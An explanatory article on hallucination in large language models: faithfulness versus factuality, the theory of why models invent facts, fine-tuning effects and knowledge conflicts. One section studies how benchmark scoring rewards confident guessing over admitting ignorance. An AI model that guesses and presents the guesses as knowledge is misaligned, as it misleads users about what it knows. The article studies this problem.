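# Context-unfaithful and parametric hallucinations in large language models: causes, detection and reduction

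## Two kinds of error and how to tell them apart

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Researchers call its output a hallucination when the text is fluent but false, or not supported by the material the model was given. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces its early, positive use in computer vision to work on sharpening and filling in images, where the extra detail was the aim. Machine translation researchers then used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and summarisation researchers used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu,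 Gangal and colleagues, 2025) follows the word from there to its looser present use, which covers any fluent factual mistake, whether or not the model had a document to work from.

The word "hallucination" now covers two kinds of error. A model can misreport a text it was given, or it can state a falsehood based on patterns it learned in training, with no supplied text involved. Rereading the supplied text exposes a misreport, but detecting a false answer to a question asked without a text requires outside evidence.

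### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. In symbols, the probability of an answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t};\, \theta)$$

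The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it gains most of its factual knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then uses pairs of instructions and responses to teach it to answer requests rather than just continue text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback further adjusts it towards responses that people prefer. The model's knowledge of subjects such as geography or history is spread across $\theta$, which has no separate entry for each fact and no record of where it came from.

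The other input, $c$, is the context, meaning everything the model receives when it answers, including the prompt, documents, search results, code files and tool output. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to $c$ before the model answers, so a model with fixed weights can answer questions about yesterday's news or a company's private files. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) call knowledge stored in the weights parametric knowledge and information in the context contextual knowledge. For a given question, the two may agree, they may conflict, or both may be missing.

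Content can therefore reach an answer from $\theta$ or from $c$, and the finished text does not show which. Each token also depends on the tokens already written, $y_{<t}$, so an early mistake can compound, as Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) note in *The Map of Misbelief*. For example, an answer that starts by putting an office in the wrong city may well go on to describe that city.

### Two definitions and one memo

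A context-unfaithful hallucination is a statement that the model presents as based on the supplied context but that the context contradicts or does not support. A parametric hallucination is a false statement that the model makes confidently from its weights rather than from a supplied text. Checking for the first kind means comparing the statement with the supplied context to test its faithfulness (agreement with that context), while checking for the second means comparing it with facts about the world to test its factuality (agreement with the world).

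Take a short office memo:

> From 2 March our Australian team will work from a new office in Sydney. Sydney is the capital of Australia, so most of our government clients will be close by. Priya Nair will run the office.

The second sentence contains a mistake, since the capital of Australia is Canberra. Suppose the rest is correct. An employee pastes the memo into a chatbot and asks, "Going by the memo, where is the new Australian office?" Here are four answers the model might give.

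| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The memo supports it** | "In Sydney, from 2 March." | "In Sydney, the capital of Australia." |
| **The memo does not support it** | "In Sydney, the capital of New South Wales." | "In Sydney, the capital of Queensland." |

Nobody objects to the plain answer with the date, and nobody defends Queensland, whose capital is Brisbane. People argue about the other two.

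### Unsupported but true

The New South Wales answer is correct, and a reader might find the extra detail useful, but it isn't in the memo and so doesn't belong in an answer about what the memo contains. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call this a factual hallucination. They found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate it, but favoured doing so where it improves the summary.

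Maynez and colleagues' own data show why a strict rule is awkward, because checking only for support does not separate background knowledge from invention. They gave annotators 500 BBC articles, each with four machine summaries and one by a journalist, and asked them to mark every span the article did not support. By that standard, 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries contained a hallucination, against 73.1 percent for the best machine. Journalists routinely add background, such as the year of an election that the article leaves undated. Maynez and colleagues presumed these additions were correct and did not check them, whereas they found that roughly nine in ten of the best machine's hallucinated summaries were false. The models date from 2020 and the rates are out of date, but the problem with the standard remains.

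There is also a grey area in what counts as support. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the case of an article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who became the youngest man to wear "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary had him winning the Masters Tournament six times. Golf followers know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket, so to them the article plainly supports the summary. To anyone else it does not. Ding and colleagues made a separate label for this, "Out-Dependent". With $D$ for the document, $E$ for outside knowledge and $s$ for the sentence, the label applies when $D \nvDash s$ but $E \cup D \vDash s$: the document alone does not imply the sentence, but the document plus outside knowledge does. (An earlier benchmark, FaithBench, had filed some such cases as "benign".)

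The annotators put about 9 percent of the 2,044 summary sentences in this class, which is enough to change a reported error rate. For GPT-5, they judged about 6 percent of sentences unfaithful and put another 16 percent in the unsettled categories. A strict annotator who counted both groups as errors could report a rate of 22 percent from the same summaries. Published rates of unfaithfulness are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each set of annotators labelled unsettled cases.

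### Supported but false

The answer "In Sydney, the capital of Australia" matches the memo exactly but is wrong about Australia. It is not a hallucination under either definition, because it is faithful to the memo and its false content came from there rather than from the model's weights. An employee could still repeat the error to a client, so faithfulness alone does not make an answer safe to use.

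The disagreement is greater when the model departs from the text to say something true. Liu and colleagues imagine a model given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in open question answering might not, because it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, *HalluLens* counts the answer as a hallucination even though it is true. It adds that when a source contradicts a well-known fact, someone has to decide whether following the instruction or being factual matters more for the application.

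Much of this disagreement goes away if the answer is open about what it is doing. Consider: "In Sydney. The memo describes it as the capital, but that is Canberra." This reports the memo accurately and is right about the world. The words "presented as resting on the supplied context" in the definition are there for such cases. A correction marked as a correction breaks neither standard, and the same correction passed off as the memo's content breaks faithfulness. (What models in fact do when memory and text disagree is an experimental question about knowledge conflicts, and a separate one.)

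### The standard and the origin

A single sentence can be both context-unfaithful and parametric, because the two terms describe different things. A statement is context-unfaithful if it fails the standard of being faithful to the supplied text, which anyone can check by comparing the answer with that text. "Parametric" describes where the content came from, so applying it is a claim about what happened inside the model.

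The Queensland answer is both kinds of error. It is unfaithful because the memo doesn't mention Queensland. It is also false, and it came from the model's weights, since the memo cannot have supplied it. If the model had instead answered "In Sydney, from 12 March," it would have contradicted the memo, but we would have no reason to suspect that it remembered some other opening date. More likely, it misread or miscopied the memo, which would make the answer context-unfaithful only. Ding and colleagues give a real example. An article described José Aldo's eighth defence of his title, against Conor McGregor, and a summary called it McGregor's eighth defence. Every element of the summary was in the article, but the model attributed the defence to the wrong man.

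The same error can fall into a different category depending on the model's context. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital is a clear case of parametric hallucination if nothing in its context says so, but it may only be copying if the context includes a memo that makes the same mistake.

Hajji and colleagues argue that the usual division into faithfulness and factuality mixes up the source of an error with the criterion for judging it. They are right, and the same criticism applies to any scheme that treats "from memory" and "against the text" as mutually exclusive. But they go too far in claiming that under this division any factually correct output counts as faithful. Neither Maynez and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues define faithfulness that way.

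### Classifying a case

Five questions, taken in order, settle most cases.

1. Is there a factual claim? "Would you like to know more?" has nothing to check. If a sentence makes several claims, take them one at a time.
2. Does the answer present the claim as resting on a supplied text? If there is no such text, or the answer openly offers the claim as outside knowledge, skip to question 4.
3. Does the text support the claim? If not, the claim is context-unfaithful. Note whether the text contradicts it or is merely silent, and whether common knowledge would close the gap.
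4. Is the claim true in the world? If it is, stop here. If nobody can establish the answer, record "unknown" and not "false".
5. Where did the false content come from? If the supplied text contains it, the text is at fault. If the model garbled something in the text, the error is context-unfaithful only. If the text has nothing of the kind, the weights are the likely origin, and a confident assertion is a parametric hallucination.

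The New South Wales answer fails question 3 and stops at question 4, so it is only context-unfaithful. The Queensland answer fails questions 3 and 4 and goes on to question 5.

Question 5 is the weak point, because we can only infer where an error came from. Many people believe Sydney is the capital, and some have surely written so online. If the memo and the weights both make the same mistake likely, we can't tell from the output which one caused it. Researchers can sometimes design tests that avoid this problem. Ridder and colleagues built questions on Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, later than the training data of the models they tested, so a model that answered correctly and in detail had to be using the context. Without such a design, "parametric" usually means that the claim is false and nobody can find it in the context.

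### Other names for the same things

Most of the literature uses other terms, and some have changed meaning over time. The most common pair is "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by where their content comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that is not there. Ji and colleagues kept the terms but classified hallucinations by whether they contradict the source. Intrinsic output contradicts it, and extrinsic output is something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two classifications usually agree. They can differ when a summary recombines names from the document into a claim the document doesn't address, which is intrinsic under the first definition and extrinsic under the second. Both kinds are context-unfaithful.

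*HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, then changed the definitions so that "intrinsic" means inconsistent with the input and "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data. They want to keep hallucination separate from factuality because the world changes and its facts can be controversial, whereas the input and the training data are fixed for a given model. In their example, a model with training data up to September 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. This was false by December 2024, because Paris had held the games that summer, but it matched the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. It does count as a parametric hallucination under the definition given above.

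Bang and colleagues have a point. A stale fact and an invented bookstore are different failures, and a model that declines to answer when unsure will avoid the invention, but its stale facts will remain. However, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD* that inconsistency with training data is hard to test. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, but a model may have learned something else from another source, so a clash with Wikipedia does not prove a clash with the training data. Users can check an answer against the world but not against a training corpus, which is a good reason to use the world as the reference.

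Huang and colleagues use "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify. They use "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the user's instruction, the context, or the answer's own logic. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the terms "closed-domain" and "open-domain", and Fan and colleagues use "in-context" and "in-parameter".

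| Source | Nearest to context-unfaithful | Nearest to parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic (misuses the document's material) and extrinsic (adds other material) | No separate term |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic (contradicts the source) and extrinsic (cannot be verified from it) | No separate term |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic (inconsistent with the input) | Extrinsic (inconsistent with training data) |
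| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness, subtype "context inconsistency" | Factuality |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Closed-domain | Open-domain |
| Fan and colleagues | In-context | In-parameter |

Papers define "extrinsic" differently. For Ji and colleagues, the New South Wales answer is extrinsic because the memo neither supports nor contradicts it. For Bang and colleagues, the same answer is by their wording intrinsic, because it agrees with the training data but lacks support in the input. Papers do confuse the two definitions. Hajji and colleagues, for example, credit the training-data definition to Ji and colleagues, whose survey compares output with the source. The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, defines a faithfulness hallucination as a failure to follow the user's instructions. Under its definitions, a correct answer can be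 a factual hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it.

Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluator specify a reference world $W$ that determines what is true, a view function $V$ that determines what the model can see of that world, and a conflict policy $P$ that determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then labels each claim $c$ in the response to an input $x$ as true, false or unknown, and the response contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the memo example, if the policy is that the memo overrides everything, Sydney counts as the capital and "the capital is Canberra" is a hallucination. If the world overrides the memo, that claim is true and "the capital is Sydney" is the hallucination.

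This approach is useful, and the companion benchmark *HalluWorld* (2026) applies it in artificial environments where the rules determine every label in advance. But it does not fully replace the older test of whether the source supports a claim. If the memo is the only reference, the New South Wales claim is labelled "unknown", which is not a hallucination, unless the evaluator also stipulates that the memo is complete. Someone who wants a summary with nothing added needs the older, stricter test.

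### Is unfaithfulness just disobedience?

Fan and colleagues object to measuring faithfulness to a context, arguing that whether a model stays within a supplied text is "tightly entangled with instruction-following ability", meaning the ability to use only the given material when told to. A benchmark of unfaithfulness may therefore measure how well a model follows instructions rather than how prone it is to hallucinate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* partly supports this objection, since its definition of closed-domain hallucination assumes that the model was told to use only the context.

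The objection is largely right for additions that are true. A model that adds New South Wales has the fact right, and its error is including it. If the prompt allows background information, the addition is no longer an error.

Even with such permission, "12 March" and McGregor's eighth defence would be wrong under any instruction that asked about the text, because they misreport it. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two failures with a pair of examples. In the first, a model told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish answers "Paris" instead, which is true but isn't the translation requested. In the second, a model is told to summarise a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region. It produces a summary, as instructed, but misreports the passage by placing the source in mountain ranges.

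Obedience also doesn't explain false additions. Ridder and colleagues asked models about facts too recent for them to have learned, and left the passage with the answer out of half the prompts. The models still gave specific answers to prompts without the passage, and these answers were invented, since the models had no true fact to hold back.

"According to the memo, the office is in the capital of Queensland" also misinforms the reader about what the memo says, whatever caused the error. Fan and colleagues accept something close to this in their own benchmark, which counts a claim as hallucinated if the work it cites exists but does not contain what the model attributes to it. Their objection holds only as a warning about scores. A single rate of unfaithfulness combines cases where the model disregards the text, misreads it or invents something. To distinguish these cases, a benchmark has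 to publish the instruction it gave the model and count contradictions separately from additions.

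## Why models state false things from memory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some errors from memory come from mistakes in the training data, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories repeated on the web. But the three wrong birthdays that a model gave for Kalai had probably never been published. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on perfectly accurate text would still invent dates like these. They later published a revised version of the argument, with new experiments, in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

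### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid. A language model can do the sorting without extra training because it already assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a chosen cut-off can be counted as valid. They show that a model that sorts badly in this way must also write many falsehoods.

Suppose there is a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat p$. Half the items in the sorting test come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The cut-off is $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the sorting test ("is it valid?"), then

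$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The factor of two comes from the sorting mistakes on each side of the cut-off. A falsehood above the cut-off has weight $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. Below the cut-off, the sorting mistakes are true statements to which the model gives too little probability. The model can give these statements a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. If it puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does, the rest goes to falsehoods.

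The term $\delta$ is the gap between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it. Kalai and colleagues treat a small gap as a weak form of calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average forecast of rain matches how often it rains. Pre-training should make $\delta$ small. If there were a gap, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by a constant would lower the training loss, so training will tend to make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough.

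A single birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, is a simple example of the bound. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is wrong on the half of the test made up of true dates, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. With $\delta$ equal to zero, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7 percent. A model that guesses uniformly is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7 percent.

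The proof does not depend on the transformer architecture or on generating text one word at a time. It assumes error-free training text, but errors in the data would probably lead models to make more false statements.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard for models because they follow no learnable pattern, unlike spelling, which models rarely get wrong. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which one could in principle count. It is the fraction of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

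The reasoning goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings in an unfamiliar wood are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly a fifth. Similarly, facts that appear once in a corpus can be used to estimate how much the corpus has missed. The bound would hold even if a model memorised every birthday that appears once, because the errors come from people whose birthdays never appeared.

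With $N$ training examples, and with at least 99 percent probability, the full statement is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, or 364 for a birthday. The corrections are not always small. With $\delta$ at zero and a million examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent guarantees an error rate of only about 8 percent. With a billion examples the guarantee rises to about 19 percent.

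The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is an independent, uniformly random draw, that there is only one way to write it, and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Many real facts are less arbitrary. A surname, for example, gives some clue to a nationality. The bound implies nothing about country capitals, which appear repeatedly in the training data and which models rarely get wrong.

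Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not include questions or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of facts it leaves out. Removing the dependence on corpus size requires an extra assumption about how regular the facts' probabilities are.

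Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies and again found fewer falsehoods when fewer facts appeared only once.

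They also tested the role of $\delta$ by deliberately making models miscalibrated. When they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training, one small model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40 percent. The theory predicts this drop if repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well. But in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition cut it by only 8 to 10 percent.

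The singleton account has trouble explaining errors in references to published papers. A paper's title usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page and other papers' bibliographies, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing references, as well as software packages (see code generation). Kalai and colleagues reply that the account gives only a lower bound, so the actual error rate can be higher, and they suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. They place letter-counting errors in the same class. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which a model receives as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

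### Why abstention escapes the bound

The theorem also applies to a model that answers every question with "I don't know" and so makes no errors. This model always gives the same reply, which is rare in the training text, so the gap $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound is zero or below. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pre-training. Their example of a system that doesn't hallucinate has a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, lists the inevitability of hallucination as a misconception.

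In the theorem, calibration means only that the model's output resembles the training text in one respect. A user would instead call a model well calibrated if it admitted ignorance whenever it was likely to be wrong. A model that abstains more than the training text does is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. Later training can therefore break the link between rare facts and errors, and it seems to move models away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in which the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

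### Errors on facts the model has

Missing facts do not explain every error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions and put them to models without web access. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both except for one decisive fact, which rules one of them out. The researchers also asked each model about that fact separately for each scientist.

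| Model and thinking setting | Wrong scientist chosen | Of these errors, both facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 80% |

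Newer models have since replaced these, and Gemini's low error rate is somewhat suspect because Gemini helped write the questions. The right-hand column shows that in between about a third and four fifths of the errors, the model had answered both underlying questions correctly. It got both wrong in at most 5.5 percent of errors. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings made no errors at all, so the models could compare the two people. They failed when they had to recall the decisive fact while other associations pointed to a different answer.

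Hu and colleagues attribute false answers to associations that are common in the training text. Physics writing connects special relativity with Einstein so often that a model asked for a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory may still answer "Einstein". Their theorem to this effect assumes much of what it concludes, because it supposes that the prompt doesn't change how the model weighs the two candidate answers against each other, so training frequency determines the answer.

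Hu and colleagues also found that, in all eight settings, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the better known of the two. GPT-5.2 at its high setting, for instance, chose wrongly 8.2 percent of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5 percent of the time when not. This goes against the simplest version of the idea, that fame drives the errors. The researchers therefore suggest that the errors depend on the link between a particular person and a particular award, employer or field. They couldn't check this directly, because the training data of these models is secret.

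In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three open models on facts about them. The people in each pair shared a fact, and the researchers varied how often it appeared with one person rather than the other. The larger the imbalance, the more the models favoured the person who had appeared with the fact more often. The effect occurred in all three models, but its slope was about ten times as steep in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

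Real questions contain several such associations. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not belong to an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton did play with the All-Stars, but the model outputs Clapton. Tong and colleagues explain that the record label fits both men, but the model may associate it more strongly with Clapton. To test the effect of such phrases, they returned to the scientist questions and blanked out single phrases inside the model, which often changed its preference sharply.

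However, strong associations do not by themselves cause errors. Tong and colleagues measured how much more often a model mentioned an attribute when describing one scientist than when describing the other. The difference was about as large for questions the model got right (0.32) as for those it got wrong (0.34). Pairs of phrases within the question favoured opposite answers more often when the model was wrong (19 percent of the time) than when it was right (14 percent), but this modest difference leaves much about the errors unexplained.

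### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on example answers, some of which contain facts the model has never learned. Several researchers had suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S model and questions built from Wikidata.

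The researchers first tested what the model knew. For each question, they used ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples per prompt. If no answer was correct, they labelled the fact "Unknown". They grouped the other facts by how reliably the model answered correctly, and labelled a fact "HighlyKnown" if the top answer was always right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different proportions of unknown facts.

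The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, since the model had hardly absorbed them. The harm came with longer training. A linear fit gave

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

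where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and each $N$ counts the examples of that kind that the model had learned. Every unknown fact learned cost slightly more accuracy than a known one gained.

When a model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts, its accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5 percent at the early stopping point to 25.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts, which it had always got right before fine-tuning, fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. The accuracy of a model trained for just as long on HighlyKnown facts alone barely changed.

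This is good evidence that such training damages recall of older knowledge, but it is less clear whether it also teaches the model to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers as hallucinations, and their model always had to answer. Accuracy would therefore fall in the same way whether the training had overwritten memories or made the model more likely to guess.

Other studies give some support to both readings. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. This looks like a learned habit, and it suggests that answering those examples with "I don't know" would teach a better one. In 2025 Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in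 unrelated contexts, so the model can give them in answer to unrelated questions.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Models carry some internal signal of what they know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Manipulating these features changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The features also interfere with the components that normally carry facts about the entity to the place where the model writes its answer.

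Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat fine-tuning. They infer that fine-tuning adapted an existing mechanism to trigger refusals. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic described a compatible circuit in 2025, in which a "can't answer" signal is on by default and familiarity with the subject suppresses it. The model therefore answers questions about well-known names and declines those about unknown ones.

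Recognizing a person's name turns off a model's refusal to answer, even when the model has not learned the fact requested. The answer it then gives tends to suit the person, because it has learned other things about them. An example from Kalai and colleagues fits this explanation, although nobody has traced its cause inside the model. They asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The university is right and the subject is close, but no such dissertation exists.

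The answer sounds confident because the signal that permits an answer reflects how familiar the model is with the person, which is a poor guide to whether it knows the title of their dissertation. This kind of signal also would not prevent the errors that Hu and colleagues found, because in those cases the model knew both scientists and usually the decisive facts.

### Does grading reward guessing?

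Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

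Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so in this account their choices gradually favour models that guess. The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show what accuracy does not measure.

| Standard prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

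o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues stated in the prompt that abstaining would earn no credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8 percent right, against 20.2 percent for o4-mini. It had ranked lower only because it abstained instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question, a remedy discussed further under ways of reducing these errors.

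The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the causal claim is less secure. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores make a method for reducing hallucination look bad, and that stating the scoring rule in the question makes the same method look good. They did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. GPT-5-mini is also something of a counterexample to their own account, since OpenAI released a model that abstains on most of these questions despite what that does to its accuracy. Developers set their own training rewards, and a public leaderboard does not stop them from rewarding abstention. (Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.)

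Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely say how serious a mistake would be for them. A test with explicit penalties may therefore not show how a model behaves when it has to infer the stakes.

A model can abstain at the right moments only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, that abstaining would earn 75 percent of the credit for a correct answer, or 90 percent in another run. Those rewards create the same incentives as a penalty of three or nine points for each error. Scored with the penalties, all four models finished below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Training under the old scoring rules may have made them overconfident, and if so, better rules could help. But some errors are hard to detect. When Hu and colleagues tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B,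 on their scientist questions, it was often confident in its wrong answers, and methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, detected these errors little better than chance.

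## Why models depart from a text they have been given

Putting the facts in the prompt can prevent recall errors, as it did in most of Hu and colleagues' tests on pairs of scientists. But a model can still depart from the given text in two ways.

Models depart from a given text for two reasons. One is memory override, in which the model gives an answer stored in its weights instead of the one in the text. Suppose an office memo names Sydney as Australia's capital, and an employee asks which city the memo describes as the capital. If the model replies "Canberra", it has replaced the memo's claim with one from training. The other is misreading, in which the weights hold no competing answer and the model garbles or stretches the text. For example, it might write "Our government clients will be close by", dropping the memo's word "most", or "Priya Nair takes charge on 2 March", when the memo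 gives that date for the move and no date for Nair's appointment. A method that suppresses memory might correct "Canberra", but it would not correct the mistake about Nair.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the text and the weights give different answers. They usually create one on purpose, by planting a false statement in the text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name and asked again. In one example the altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the model still answered that the country's enemy in the First World War was Germany. Their measure was the memorisation ratio,

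$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that gave the original name and $p_s$ the share that gave the substitute.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used newly written passages instead of editing old ones. They asked each of eight models questions without any accompanying text and recorded the answers. For each answer, ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different one, and an entailment model (a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another) checked that the passage supported it. One passage says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has a royal palace and numerous museums. The models usually gave the answer that such passages supported.

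*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts the models tested by Longpre and colleagues, which ignored the document about 47 percent of the time, with those tested by Xie and colleagues, which followed it about 96 percent of the time.

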